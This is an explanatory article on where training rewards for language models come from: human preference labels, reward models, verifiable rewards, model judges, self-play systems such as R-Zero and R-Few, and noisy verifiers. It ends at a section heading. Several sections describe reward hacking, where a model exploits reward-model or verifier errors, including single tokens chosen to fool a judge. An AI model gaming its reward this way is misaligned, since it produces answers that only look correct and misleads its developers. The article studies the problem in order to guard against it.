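# Human-Anchored Annotation as a Training Signal Independent of Model Judgment

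## Where a reward comes from when no program can check the answer

Human-anchored annotation is the practice of training an AI model on judgments of its outputs that trace back to identifiable people. For example, a physician reads two replies to a patient's question and marks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce replies like it. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, relied on human judgments to build the first widely used assistants. Since then, they have shifted much of the grading to other models and to programs that check answers automatically. A proposal from 2026 would partly reverse this shift. Programs would still grade the answers they can check, but qualified people, not models, would decide which of the remaining answers are right.

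### How a reward changes a model

During pretraining, developers feed a language model a very large body of text, mostly from the web. They adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a base model completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about senators, executive orders and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

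This further training is called post-training. Part of it is imitation, in which developers show the model good answers and it learns to produce similar ones. The other large part is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, something gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process then repeats.

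In one question from Lambert's book, the task is to add all the prime numbers below 20, which gives 77. If the model writes four answers and only one of them is 77, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, subtracts the group's average (0.25) from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (0.43). The correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. These numbers determine how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of each answer. If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every difference from the average would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

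The optimizer would make the same update if a wrong answer had received the reward of 1. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the source of the reward, which defines what training aims at, from the optimizer, which determines only how to get there and how far to move in one step. Nothing later in training therefore corrects a faulty reward.

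In a harder item, a patient who has been on an antidepressant for a year feels well and asks whether to stop. One clinician would start to taper the drug, another would continue it because of the risk of relapse, and each could defend the advice. Such disagreement is common in medicine. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyzed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on whether an AI's reply met a written criterion, and found disagreement on 22.5% of the cases. With only about two judgments per case, a larger panel would probably have disagreed more often. In an audit of 124 urology consultations described in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

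### Reward models

Nobody can look up the right reply to the antidepressant question, but people can compare replies. Lambert's intuition is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. A training run produces far too many answers for people to read, so developers collect a limited set of human choices and use them to train a reward model that scores the rest.

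A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. To fit it, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives replies A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the formula puts the probability that a person prefers A at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

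Suppose the model gives a score of 2.0 to reply A, which advises tapering, and 1.0 to reply B, which advises staying on the drug. The predicted chance that a clinician prefers A is then 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the clinician's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the clinician picked A and 1.31 if the clinician picked B. In the second case, the update is larger and pulls the two scores together. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

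The formula can partly represent a split among experts. If six out of ten clinicians prefer A, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of 0.6/0.4, about 0.41, which is a weak preference. That number doesn't include the reasons for the split, and if someone reduces the ten votes to a single "A wins" before fitting, the split is lost too.

A preference is also relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives shown. A labeler who sees two wrong totals for the prime numbers can still pick one, perhaps because its working is tidier.

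InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for this kind of training, used a reward model built from about 33,000 prompts. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model then scored answers during reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts. This step is vulnerable because no labeler has seen the answers being scored, and a learned reward is only an approximation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, notes that the model being trained can find the reward's errors. High scores then stop indicating good answers, a problem called reward hacking. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

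### Verifiable rewards

The sum of primes needs none of this, because a short program can extract the final answer, compare it with 77 and return 1 or 0. For code, the program runs the model's solution against tests. Such a verifiable reward takes almost no compute, is the same every time and leaves the optimizer fewer flaws to exploit, so many developers of reasoning models dropped the drift penalty. *What Broke & Why* advises making a task verifiable whenever possible.

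Often a program can't check an answer, even where a correct one exists. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of mathematics problems from real exams had a single-term numerical answer that simple rules could check. Across a wider range of subjects, the share was 45.4%. The remaining questions had free-text answers, which a correct response can phrase in many ways. The antidepressant question is even harder to check, because a program could confirm that a reply contains the word "gradually" but could not determine whether the advice suits the patient.

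### Model judges

When no program can check an answer, the usual alternative is a model judge, a language model instructed to grade answers. In the simplest setup, the judge receives a question and two answers, with instructions to weigh qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness and to ignore length and order, and picks the better answer. It does the human labeler's job, but the choice depends on the model's judgment of quality instead of the labeler's.

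Developers can narrow a judge's task by giving it a reference answer. Su and colleagues took 638,000 college-level exam items, with questions and answers written by subject experts, removed the multiple-choice options, and asked a judge only whether the end of each response matched the expert's answer. Two judges, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o, gave nearly the same verdicts. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance with a maximum of 1, exceeded 0.86 in mathematics and 0.88 across the other subjects. This agreement suggests that matching against a reference is a fairly well-defined task, though it can't rule out errors the two models share. Without the reference, Su and colleagues note, verification is as hard as finding the first mistake in a response.

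For questions with no single reference answer, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria specific to the prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a calculation in which the judge marks each criterion as met or not. The reward is the combined weight of the desirable criteria the reply meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, divided by the total weight of all criteria. Suppose the rubric for the antidepressant reply has two desirable criteria, warning against stopping abruptly (weight 5) and mentioning relapse (weight 3), and one undesirable criterion, dictating a tapering schedule without knowing the dose (weight 2). A reply that gives the warning, omits relapse and dictates no schedule earns (5 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

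None of these three criteria addresses whether to stop, which is the contested part. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* distinguishes two kinds of criteria. If clinicians disagree about whether an AI-written note preserved an emergency instruction, somebody made an error, and a second look can fix it, but they can have defensible reasons to differ about whether a note is complete enough. The warning about abrupt stopping is a criterion of the first kind. If the rubric's author added "recommends continuing treatment" and gave it 5 points, the rubric would reward one side of a defensible disagreement.

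Another model often writes the rubrics, since a training set needs one for every prompt. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), subject experts instead grade a small sample of rewritten queries, and the researchers distil those grades into a rubric that a model can apply. Even with a rubric based on human grades, the choice of judge (the model that applies it) still matters. *Judging the Judges* (2026) held the rubric fixed, swapped the judge and got a meaningfully different trained model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), however, argues that post-training can tolerate a good deal of error in the judge's scores.

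### Whose judgment it is, and when

| Signal | When the judgment happens | Who settles the sum of primes | Who settles the antidepressant question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to human choices | Before the run, when labelers compare sample answers; the reward model extrapolates from there | The labelers, who may be choosing between two wrong totals | The labelers, whether or not they are clinicians |
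| Verifiable reward | Before the run, when someone fixes the answer key or the tests | Arithmetic, which anyone can redo | Nobody, for want of a key |
| Model judge with a reference answer | When an author writes the reference, and again at every response | The author of the key, then the judge | The clinician whose view became the reference, then the judge |
| Model judge with a rubric | When an author picks criteria and weights, and again at every response | The rubric's author, then the judge | The rubric's author, then the judge |
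| Model judge alone | At every response | The judge | The judge |

None of these arrangements has a person read each answer as the training run produces it. They differ in whether the score is based on a person's assessment and in how much a model contributes to it. Yang and colleagues arrange the possibilities on a ladder. At the bottom, people judge every instance. One rung up, they supply criteria that a program or model can reuse. Above that are rewards that need no human evaluation, such as agreement among the model's own sampled answers. The top two rungs also automate task creation, ending in an idealized loop in which model, rewards and tasks develop together. Yang and colleagues see moving up the ladder as a path to better models, but warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit and more prone to correlated error as it loses independent evidence.

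### Phan's three grounding sources

Ivan Phan's *The Judgment Paradox* (April 2026) argues that the training step that settles whether an answer is correct should rest on one of three sources. The first is a formal system, such as the proof checker Lean, which accepts or rejects a proof by fixed rules and involves no trained model. The second is physical execution, in which code runs and gives an observable result. The third is what Phan calls traceable human experts, meaning that a developer can find out who made a judgment, with what credentials and for what reasons. A model may still write the problems, as long as it doesn't also decide the answers.

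Phan's argument depends on where the reward comes from. A model's score may carry that model's undetected faults, whereas axioms and running code don't inherit faults from a model, and a named expert can at least be questioned. Without claiming that experts are always right, Phan argues that they are the only one of these three sources that can address contested questions, which neither a proof nor a test run can decide. On the antidepressant question, that seems correct when training needs a label. It is less obviously correct over a longer period, because researchers could follow patients who stop and patients who continue. Phan himself lists experiments and the tracking of eventual outcomes as further sources of grounding for problems that experts can't yet answer.

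When experts disagree, Phan proposes keeping every judgment together with its reasons, in a format he designed, and training the model to express the disagreement. He doubts that reinforcement learning can teach this well, because it compresses everything into one score, so he prefers to fine-tune the model on example answers that lay out the competing views. Phan, an independent researcher, states that nobody has tested the pipeline, and he offers it with nine predictions and an invitation to collaborate.

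Two other kinds of human involvement are easy to mistake for what he has in mind. People wrote much of the text used in pretraining, but writing something is different from assessing it. The model is trained to predict a forum post urging readers to quit their antidepressants overnight, regardless of what a psychiatrist would think of it. Human review after deployment does involve assessment, but it doesn't by itself change the model's weights. When a clinician corrects an AI-written note before filing it, the correction protects that patient, but it becomes a training signal only if a developer collects it and trains on it. The same is true of clicks on the thumbs-up button in a chat window. Lambert notes that some companies may train on these clicks and others only use them to compare models.

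### From human feedback to the recipes of 2026

Training on human judgments predates chatbots. In TAMER, an early system that Lambert describes, people scored an agent's actions one at a time and a reward model learned from the scores. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people choose between clips of Atari play, and found that in some domains such choices could teach an agent more effectively than direct interaction with the game. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019. InstructGPT then set a three-step recipe. OpenAI trained a language model to imitate roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, then fitted a reward model to human rankings, and finally used reinforcement learning to train the language model against that reward model. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection.

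In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI gave the job of comparing replies to a language model. People wrote a list of principles, and the model used one of them to choose the better of two replies. The model also critiqued and revised its own answers against the principles, and Anthropic fine-tuned it on the revised versions. The reinforcement learning step itself stayed the same. AI feedback spread quickly because it was far cheaper, and models also began to write the examples used for imitation. Tülu 3, in late 2024, started from about a million such examples, most of them generated by models such as GPT-4o. It also introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and used the method in a small final stage of about 10,000 prompts. In January 2025, DeepSeek R1 made that stage the main part of training, with large gains in mathematics and code. Over the same period, rubrics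 became an established way to extend reinforcement learning to fields where no program could grade the answers.

Training recipes in 2026 vary by developer, but a common one is to train several specialist models, each with heavy reinforcement learning in its own domain, and then merge their skills into a single student. Kimi K3 drew on nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra on more than ten each. In the merging step, called on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and the reward for each token is the logarithm of the specialist's probability for that token divided by the student's. If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.3, the reward is the logarithm of 2, or 0.69. So even when a program checked every answer used to train the specialist, the student's reward in this step comes from another model's probabilities,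 which is the kind of source Phan objects to.

Companies still buy human preference data, and many regard it as a competitive advantage, but according to Lambert nobody outside the labs knows the balance of human and AI preferences used to train the latest models. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but a strong bias. That bias can cause systematic side effects in the trained model.

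## Writing a problem and deciding its answer

Phan's rule that a model may write problems but not decide their answers distinguishes two roles. A model is a problem generator if it writes a training item and something other than a model confirms the answer. It is a verification authority if training treats its own answer as correct.

The two terms describe what a model does at one step of a pipeline, so either can apply to the same model, even for the same problem. Suppose a model writes a mathematics problem and an answer. If training rewards every response that matches this answer, the model is the verification authority, even though an ordinary program does the matching. If instead a person has worked through the arithmetic, a proof checker has accepted a proof, or code has run and produced the expected output, the model is only a problem generator.

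The phrase "verifiable reward" therefore reveals little about who decided the answer. A program that compares responses with 77 works equally well whether a mathematician or a model supplied the 77. Phan believes most synthetic data pipelines now rely on models at this step to write answer keys, tests and formal statements, though he gives no count.

### What the distinction requires

A model can write problems without influencing which answers count as right, but only if the rest of the pipeline meets certain conditions. Phan states some of them, and working through cases reveals others.

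- Someone or something has to make the check. Phan's wording varies on this. In one passage the answer "has been independently verified", and in another it is enough for the item to be "independently verifiable". Only the stricter wording works. Training uses whatever label it receives, so a wrong key that anyone could have corrected does as much damage as one that nobody could.
- The problem has to mean what people take it to mean. Phan requires this of formal proofs, where the theorem statement needs a source independent of the model. Software tests and ordinary word problems need it too.
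- The model must not choose which items people check. Phan doesn't discuss this condition, which matters whenever people can check only a sample.
- The problems have to stay close to the tasks that developers want the model to do. Phan mentions training sets curated by models as one way in which model judgment enters a pipeline, but his rule covers only the answers. The case for this condition comes from systems that write their own problems.

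### From sums to theorems

A model writes the task of adding all the primes below 20 and gives the answer as 75, because it left out 2. Training then rewards responses of 75 over responses of 77, so the mistake becomes more likely. A person who adds the primes and changes the key to 77 reverses this. From then on the reward for this item depends on the person's arithmetic, and it no longer matters who wrote the question. (Whether model-written text can pass on a model's faults by some other route is a separate issue.)

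People can rarely check everything. Suppose a model writes 10,000 sums and gets 500 of the keys wrong. Someone who checks 1,000 at random will find about 50 errors and leave about 450. The other 9,000 keys still come from the model, but the checker now knows that roughly 5% of them are wrong and can decide whether that is tolerable. If the checker instead reviews the 1,000 items where the model's confidence is lowest, they may correct more errors, perhaps 200, but they learn nothing about the error rate in the rest. Consistent mistakes are likely to be among the unchecked items, since a model that always omits the 2 will give 75 with high confidence. A developer can have people check both the low-confidence items and a random sample.

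Tests for code raise a different difficulty, because they can be incomplete or wrong. Suppose a model writes a function to return the median of a list, along with tests for it. For a list of even length, the median is the average of the two middle numbers, but this function returns the lower one. If the tests use only the lists [7] and [1, 3, 5], the function passes. Running the code establishes a fact, but only about those two lists. If a test wrongly expects the median of [1, 2, 3, 4] to be 2, the faulty function passes and a correct one fails. Phan classes model-written tests with model judges, because both apply the model's own idea of what is correct. When a programmer writes or reviews the tests, the programmer decides what the function should do and the computer determines whether it does. Even then, Phan notes, the result depends on how much the tests cover and how closely the test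 environment resembles the one where the code will run.

The same gap can occur in formal mathematics, where developers increasingly have models translate theorems from ordinary language into Lean. Suppose a textbook exercise concerns real numbers x with x² < 1, and the model writes x² < 0. No real number satisfies that condition, so any conclusion about such numbers is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it that shows nothing about the exercise. Phan also points out that a proof checker is software and can have bugs. Mistranslation is a more common risk, and the only protection against it is for someone to compare the Lean statement with the original.

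In the last case, the model is still the verification authority because nothing outside it checks the answer. A developer samples ten of the model's answers to the sum, gets 75 six times and 77 four times, and uses 75 as a pseudo-label. Voting removes mistakes that vary between samples, but it keeps any mistake that most of the samples share.

### A proof too long to read

In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, separated these roles unusually clearly. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*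 (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026). The communities certified it the day after its release, following several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks also confirmed a later version of 76,000 lines (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, defines it as the claim that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition also excludes the point 1, where the zeta function is undefined but Lean requires a value. A mathematician can compare this definition with a textbook, but must also confirm that Lean's zeta function is the usual one and that the proof assumes no extra axioms, which Lean can list. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step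 of the proof, so the mathematician does not have to.

Nobody needs to trust Claude's judgment for this, and the amount of human work depends on the length of the statement, not the proof. Peano Lab's *Training a Peano policy without trusting it*, a university course text, uses the same arrangement on a small scale. A language model suggests the next step in a proof about whole numbers and the kernel checks it, so that the model can "never become a source of mathematical authority". The text also guards against leaked test data and accidentally giving the model stronger proof tools, either of which could raise the model's score even if every proof were valid.

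The Riemann hypothesis is a favorable case, because mathematicians had studied the statement for more than 160 years. A training set might contain 100,000 theorems that a model translated last week. Comparing each one with its original would take more than 8,000 hours at five minutes per theorem. In practice people would check a sample, and it would again matter who chose the sample.

### Systems that write their own problems

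In self-play training, a model produces both the problems and the answers over many cycles. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that such systems share. A proposer writes tasks, a validator discards unsuitable ones, a solver answers the rest, and a verifier compares each answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0. The rewards then update both the proposer and the solver. The systems differ mainly in where the reference comes from.

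| System | Who writes the problems | What settles the answers | Human-labeled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The model in training | Python, by running code | None |
| R-Zero | A second copy of the model, which trains to write harder problems | The solver's most common answer | None |
| Direct Self-Evolving Optimization | A model whose weights stay fixed | The solver's most common answer | None |
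| R-Few | A model that trains to write problems and sees up to five human examples at a time, plus the people behind a web dataset | The solver's most common answer for model-written problems, the dataset's answer for human ones | 2,320 or 11,600 |

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) have one model propose and solve coding tasks. In one type of task, the proposer writes a short program and an input, Python runs the program, and the solver predicts the output. The proposer's reward is the solver's failure rate, or zero if the solver never succeeds. A task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts therefore earns the proposer 0.75. The proposer may write a pointless program, but it can't decide what the program prints. The question is also unambiguous, because the program and its input fully specify it. However, the method is limited to problems that Python can run.

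Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, dropped this restriction and let the solver supply its own reference. R-Zero starts with two copies of a base model, a challenger that writes mathematics problems and a solver. The challenger trains first. The solver answers each new problem ten times, and the share of answers that match the most common one, $\hat{p}$, determines the challenger's reward:

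$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The reward is 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 if eight agree and 0 if all ten do. A penalty discourages near-duplicate problems. The challenger then writes 8,000 problems, and R-Zero keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The solver trains on them, using its own most common answer to each problem as the pseudo-label. The challenger's prompt also asks for a final answer, but R-Zero doesn't use that answer as the label.

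This selection favors problems on which the vote is weak evidence. A label with the support of three answers out of ten has seven against it. As the challenger improved, the labels got worse. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 200 problems from each of three iterations, and in a separate check they used Gemini. The results for a model with four billion parameters were:

| Iteration | Labels matching GPT-4o | Labels matching Gemini | Solver's average mathematics score |
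|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not measured | 42.2% | 46.5 |

GPT-4o and Gemini make mistakes too, so these percentages measure agreement with another model, which is not quite the same as accuracy. The downward trend is still clear. It was steeper when the problem writer and the solver shared one set of weights. Agreement with Gemini then fell from 63.4% to 32.6% over three iterations, and the solver's score declined after the first iteration. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

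It is less clear how much the bad labels mattered. The solver kept improving until about half of them were wrong, but a smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline while about 71% of its labels still matched Gemini's. Huang and colleagues conclude that label errors are not the only cause of the eventual drop and perhaps not the main one. They suggest that a model training only on its own output may lose diversity or amplify its biases. But Huang told VentureBeat that declining label quality is a fundamental problem for this kind of training.

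R-Zero also did almost as well as training on human-labeled problems. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, the four-billion-parameter model averaged 49.9 after R-Zero and 50.5 after training on a human-labeled set. Using R-Zero first and then the human-labeled set raised the average by 2.35 points over the labeled set alone. For short mathematical answers, this experiment gives little support to the idea that a model can't usefully decide the answers it trains on. But to count votes, R-Zero needs a program that can recognize when answers are the same. Ten replies to a patient asking about antidepressants would all differ, and Huang and colleagues say that extending the method to open-ended tasks remains difficult.

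Label quality does not have to fall either. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a system that combines a small labeled set with pseudo-labels for an unlabeled pool. Over three iterations, the pseudo-labels became more accurate even as the system selected harder problems.

Benchmark scores can also miss changes in a model's resistance to reward hacking, which Shi and colleagues tested before and after self-play. With R-Zero, resistance in an eight-billion-parameter model fell from 61.0% to 34.1%. With Absolute Zero, it fell from 56.1% to 36.6% in a general seven-billion-parameter model, although it rose slightly in a small coding model. A sound source of answers evidently didn't prevent the decline. ANCHOR adds a supervisor, another language model that comments on tasks, reasoning and results but supplies no answers. With the supervisor, the R-Zero model's resistance reached 73.2%.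 The supervisor changed what the model learned without writing the problems or settling the answers, so Phan's two roles don't cover every way a model can influence training.

### A stronger model as the author

R-Zero spends much of its computing time on training the challenger. Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, published in September, leave the problem writer's weights fixed and select among its problems instead. In each round it writes 2,000 problems and then proposes rewrites of them. The solver answers each rewrite several times. If its answers agree less than before, the rewrite gets a higher score and always replaces the original. A rewrite with a lower score replaces it with probability

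$$e^{(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})/\beta}$$

where β sets how tolerant the selection is. A rewrite that scores lower by exactly β therefore survives 37% of the time. In one example, the model turned a routine calculation of remainders into a search for the smallest exponent with a given property, and the solver's uncertainty score rose from 0 to 0.89.

As in R-Zero, the solver's most common answer becomes the label. The method did slightly better than R-Zero on average across seven mathematics benchmarks (47.6 against 45.9 for a four-billion-parameter model, and 53.6 against 52.9 for an eight-billion-parameter one) and took less than half the time. But as Deng and colleagues acknowledge, a solver may give inconsistent answers because a problem is ambiguous rather than hard. The selection rule doesn't distinguish between the two, so it may favor ambiguous problems.

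Deng and colleagues' theoretical analysis helps explain why training on a model's own votes can work and what may limit it. If a model gives the right answer in six of ten attempts, training on the most common answer can push that toward ten of ten. If it gives the right answer in only four and the same wrong answer in the other six, training pushes it toward the wrong answer. They prove an upper bound on the trained model's error, but this bound can't fall below the share of problems on which the original model's most common answer was wrong. The proof covers an idealized version of the method under assumptions they can't verify for language models, and a real model could do better than the bound. Still, the guarantee is about a model becoming more consistent and doesn't show that it can discover answers it couldn't already produce.

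In one run, Deng and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write the problems for a solver with four billion parameters. The labels still came from the solver, and Claude's own answers never entered training. The average score rose from 47.6 to 49.6. Almost all of this gain came from the 2024 edition of AIME, a competition exam, where the score rose from 6.7% to 20%, or four more right answers out of 30. The changes on the other benchmarks nearly cancelled out. This run is therefore only weak evidence that better problems help even when the weaker model supplies the labels.

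### What the human examples anchor in R-Few

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced R-Few, a system that adds human data to R-Zero. They drew 1% or 5% of the 232,000 items in WebInstruct, a dataset of questions and answers from the web, which gave a pool of about 2,320 or 11,600 items. Each time the challenger writes a problem, its prompt includes zero to five of these items as examples. The "few" in the name refers to the number of examples in a single prompt.

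The solver also trains directly on the human problems. R-Few selects human and model-written problems that the solver gets right between 30% and 70% of the time. For model-written problems, "right" still means matching the solver's most common answer. For human problems, a separate part of the reward, with an extra weight of 2, applies when the response matches the answer in the dataset.

The human data therefore anchors the problems throughout, but it anchors the answers only for the items that people supplied, because every problem the challenger writes gets its label from a vote. Yu and colleagues also mention a term that rewards the challenger for staying close to the human examples. The reward formula they print doesn't contain it, so the examples seem to influence the challenger mainly through its prompt.

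On nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning, the average scores were:

| Training | Four-billion-parameter model | Eight-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of the dataset | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of the dataset | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, with the full dataset | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the larger model, R-Few slightly outperformed training on twenty times as much human data, but with the smaller one it fell well short. SPICE, which takes its reference answers from documents, scored 51.4 and 55.4 on the same benchmarks. It used no WebInstruct items and beat R-Few on the smaller model, which suggests that basing answers on outside text can help as much as a few thousand examples. Yu and colleagues took SPICE's scores from another paper instead of rerunning it, so small differences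 mean little.

Human examples improved the problems, and the clearest sign is how the problems changed during training. In R-Zero, a measure of variety in wording fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps. It recovered later only because the problems became extremely long, and longer texts contain more distinct word pairs. R-Zero's problems also became harder, largely because they were longer. With human examples, R-Few's problems became harder while their length and variety stayed steady. This is the main evidence that problems have to stay close to real tasks, since a system can otherwise meet its own measure of difficulty by writing verbose questions. Human examples from one subject usually helped most in that subject, and mathematics examples helped broadly.

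Yu and colleagues did not test whether the benefit came from the human problems or the human answers. They removed the challenger's training, its warm-up and the selection by difficulty, one at a time, and each removal lowered the scores. To separate the two effects, they could have kept the human examples in the challenger's prompt while withholding the human answers from the solver, and then done the reverse. R-Few also doesn't meet Phan's standard of traceable experts, because WebInstruct comes from web pages and a developer usually can't find out who gave an answer.

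### When the verifier is wrong

Using a separate verifier to judge the trained model's answers helps only as far as that verifier is reliable. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, distinguish two kinds of error. In a false negative, the verifier rejects a right answer, as when a rule-based checker marks 12/36 wrong because the answer key lists 1/3. In a false positive, it accepts a wrong answer, which model judges are prone to do because superficial features of a response can mislead them.

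Describing their work, Phan reports that rule-based checkers have a false-negative rate of around 38% and that model judges have false-positive rates of 35% to 68%. Phan then describes such a judge as having "35–68% accuracy", but a false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, a judge that accepts every right answer and 35% of the wrong ones would give 165 correct verdicts, an accuracy of 82.5%. At a false-positive rate of 68%, its accuracy would fall to 66%, whereas Phan's phrase implies that accuracy rises with the false-positive rate.

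The rates are still a problem after the slip is corrected. On hard problems most responses are wrong, so false positives can outnumber the right answers. If only 100 of 1,000 responses are right, a judge that accepts all 100 and has a 35% false positive rate also accepts 315 of the 900 wrong ones, and fewer than a quarter of the rewards go to right answers. At a 68% rate, the share is 14%. Phan calls these rates normal, but some of the failures he describes involve single tokens chosen to fool a judge, and ordinary mistakes may fool it less often.

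If errors were random and a developer knew their rates, the reward could be made right on average. Cai and colleagues write the false-positive rate as $\rho_0$ and the false-negative rate as $\rho_1$. A wrong answer then earns an average reward of $\rho_0$ and a right one earns $1-\rho_1$. The adjusted reward

$$r' = \frac{r - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

has an average of 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones. With rates of 35% and 5%, an accepted answer gets 1.08 and a rejected one −0.58. The formula also shows when noise becomes destructive. If the two rates add up to more than 1, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and the unadjusted reward teaches the model to be wrong. Rad, Filom and colleagues, in *Rate or Fate?*, study this boundary between noise that slows learning and noise that reverses it.

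Some theoretical work predicts that milder noise only delays learning, so more computing power would make up for it. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this by adding random errors to the rewards of two small models learning grade-school mathematics. Sampling many more answers per problem did not close the gap with noise-free training.

Real verifiers also tend to repeat the same mistakes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, examined 307,420 verdicts from four widely used verifiers by rewriting answers in mathematically equivalent forms. Any rejection of an equivalent form is provably a false negative, so no person has to adjudicate it. *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* found in arithmetic experiments that consistent false negatives had much the same effect as random noise, but consistent false positives did not. A model can learn to produce whatever wrong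 answer the verifier reliably accepts. If a verifier always accepts 75 as the sum of the primes below 20, a model that forgets the 2 gets full reward, and drawing more samples only reinforces the mistake.

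## What makes a signal independent of model judgment

A useful check has to catch the mistakes that the model in training makes. Calling a signal "independent of model judgment" suggests that it will catch them, but the phrase can mean three things.

- The signal is independent in source if no model made the judgment. A person, a proof checker and a running program all meet this condition.
- It is independent in its errors if they are uncorrelated with the errors of the model in training. The judge may still be wrong, but it is no more likely to be wrong on the items where the model is wrong.
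- It is blind if the judge reached a view before seeing the answer under review.

Each can hold without the other two. Suppose again that the model being trained leaves out 2 and gives 75 as the sum of the primes below 20.

| Who checks the answer 75 | Independent in source | Independent in errors | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hurried person skims the model's working and overlooks the missing 2 | Yes | No | No |
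| Another developer's model reads the working and notices the missing 2, though it slips on other sums | No | Yes | No |
| A second copy of the model adds the primes before seeing the answer, and also gets 75 | No | No | Yes |

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes evaluations in which a model proposes a verdict and a person reviews it. Reviewers are often hurried, and under time pressure they tend to believe the model. Even a person who judges without seeing the model's output can repeat its errors. For example, a clinician might answer a question about antidepressants before reading the model's reply, but rely on an outdated guideline that the model also learned from. The clinician would then approve the model's outdated advice.

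### The argument for human anchoring

The main argument for letting people decide the answers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training finds and reinforces wrong answers that the judge accepts.
2. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more model judges leaves many of those answers undetected.
3. People's mistakes differ enough from models' mistakes that people catch much of what models miss.
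4. Therefore, where no program can check an answer, people should decide whether it is right.

Phan's rule is about where a judgment comes from, but this argument depends on the errors the judge makes. It supports using people only because their errors are supposed to differ from those of the model in training. If a model judge's errors also differed, the argument would support using that judge too, and it would be cheaper. Phan also wants named experts because someone can question them, and that reason holds whatever errors they make.

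Researchers have directly tested the claims about training and about shared mistakes, using only models. Whether people's mistakes differ from models' is a separate question, and the answer depends on how annotators work.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

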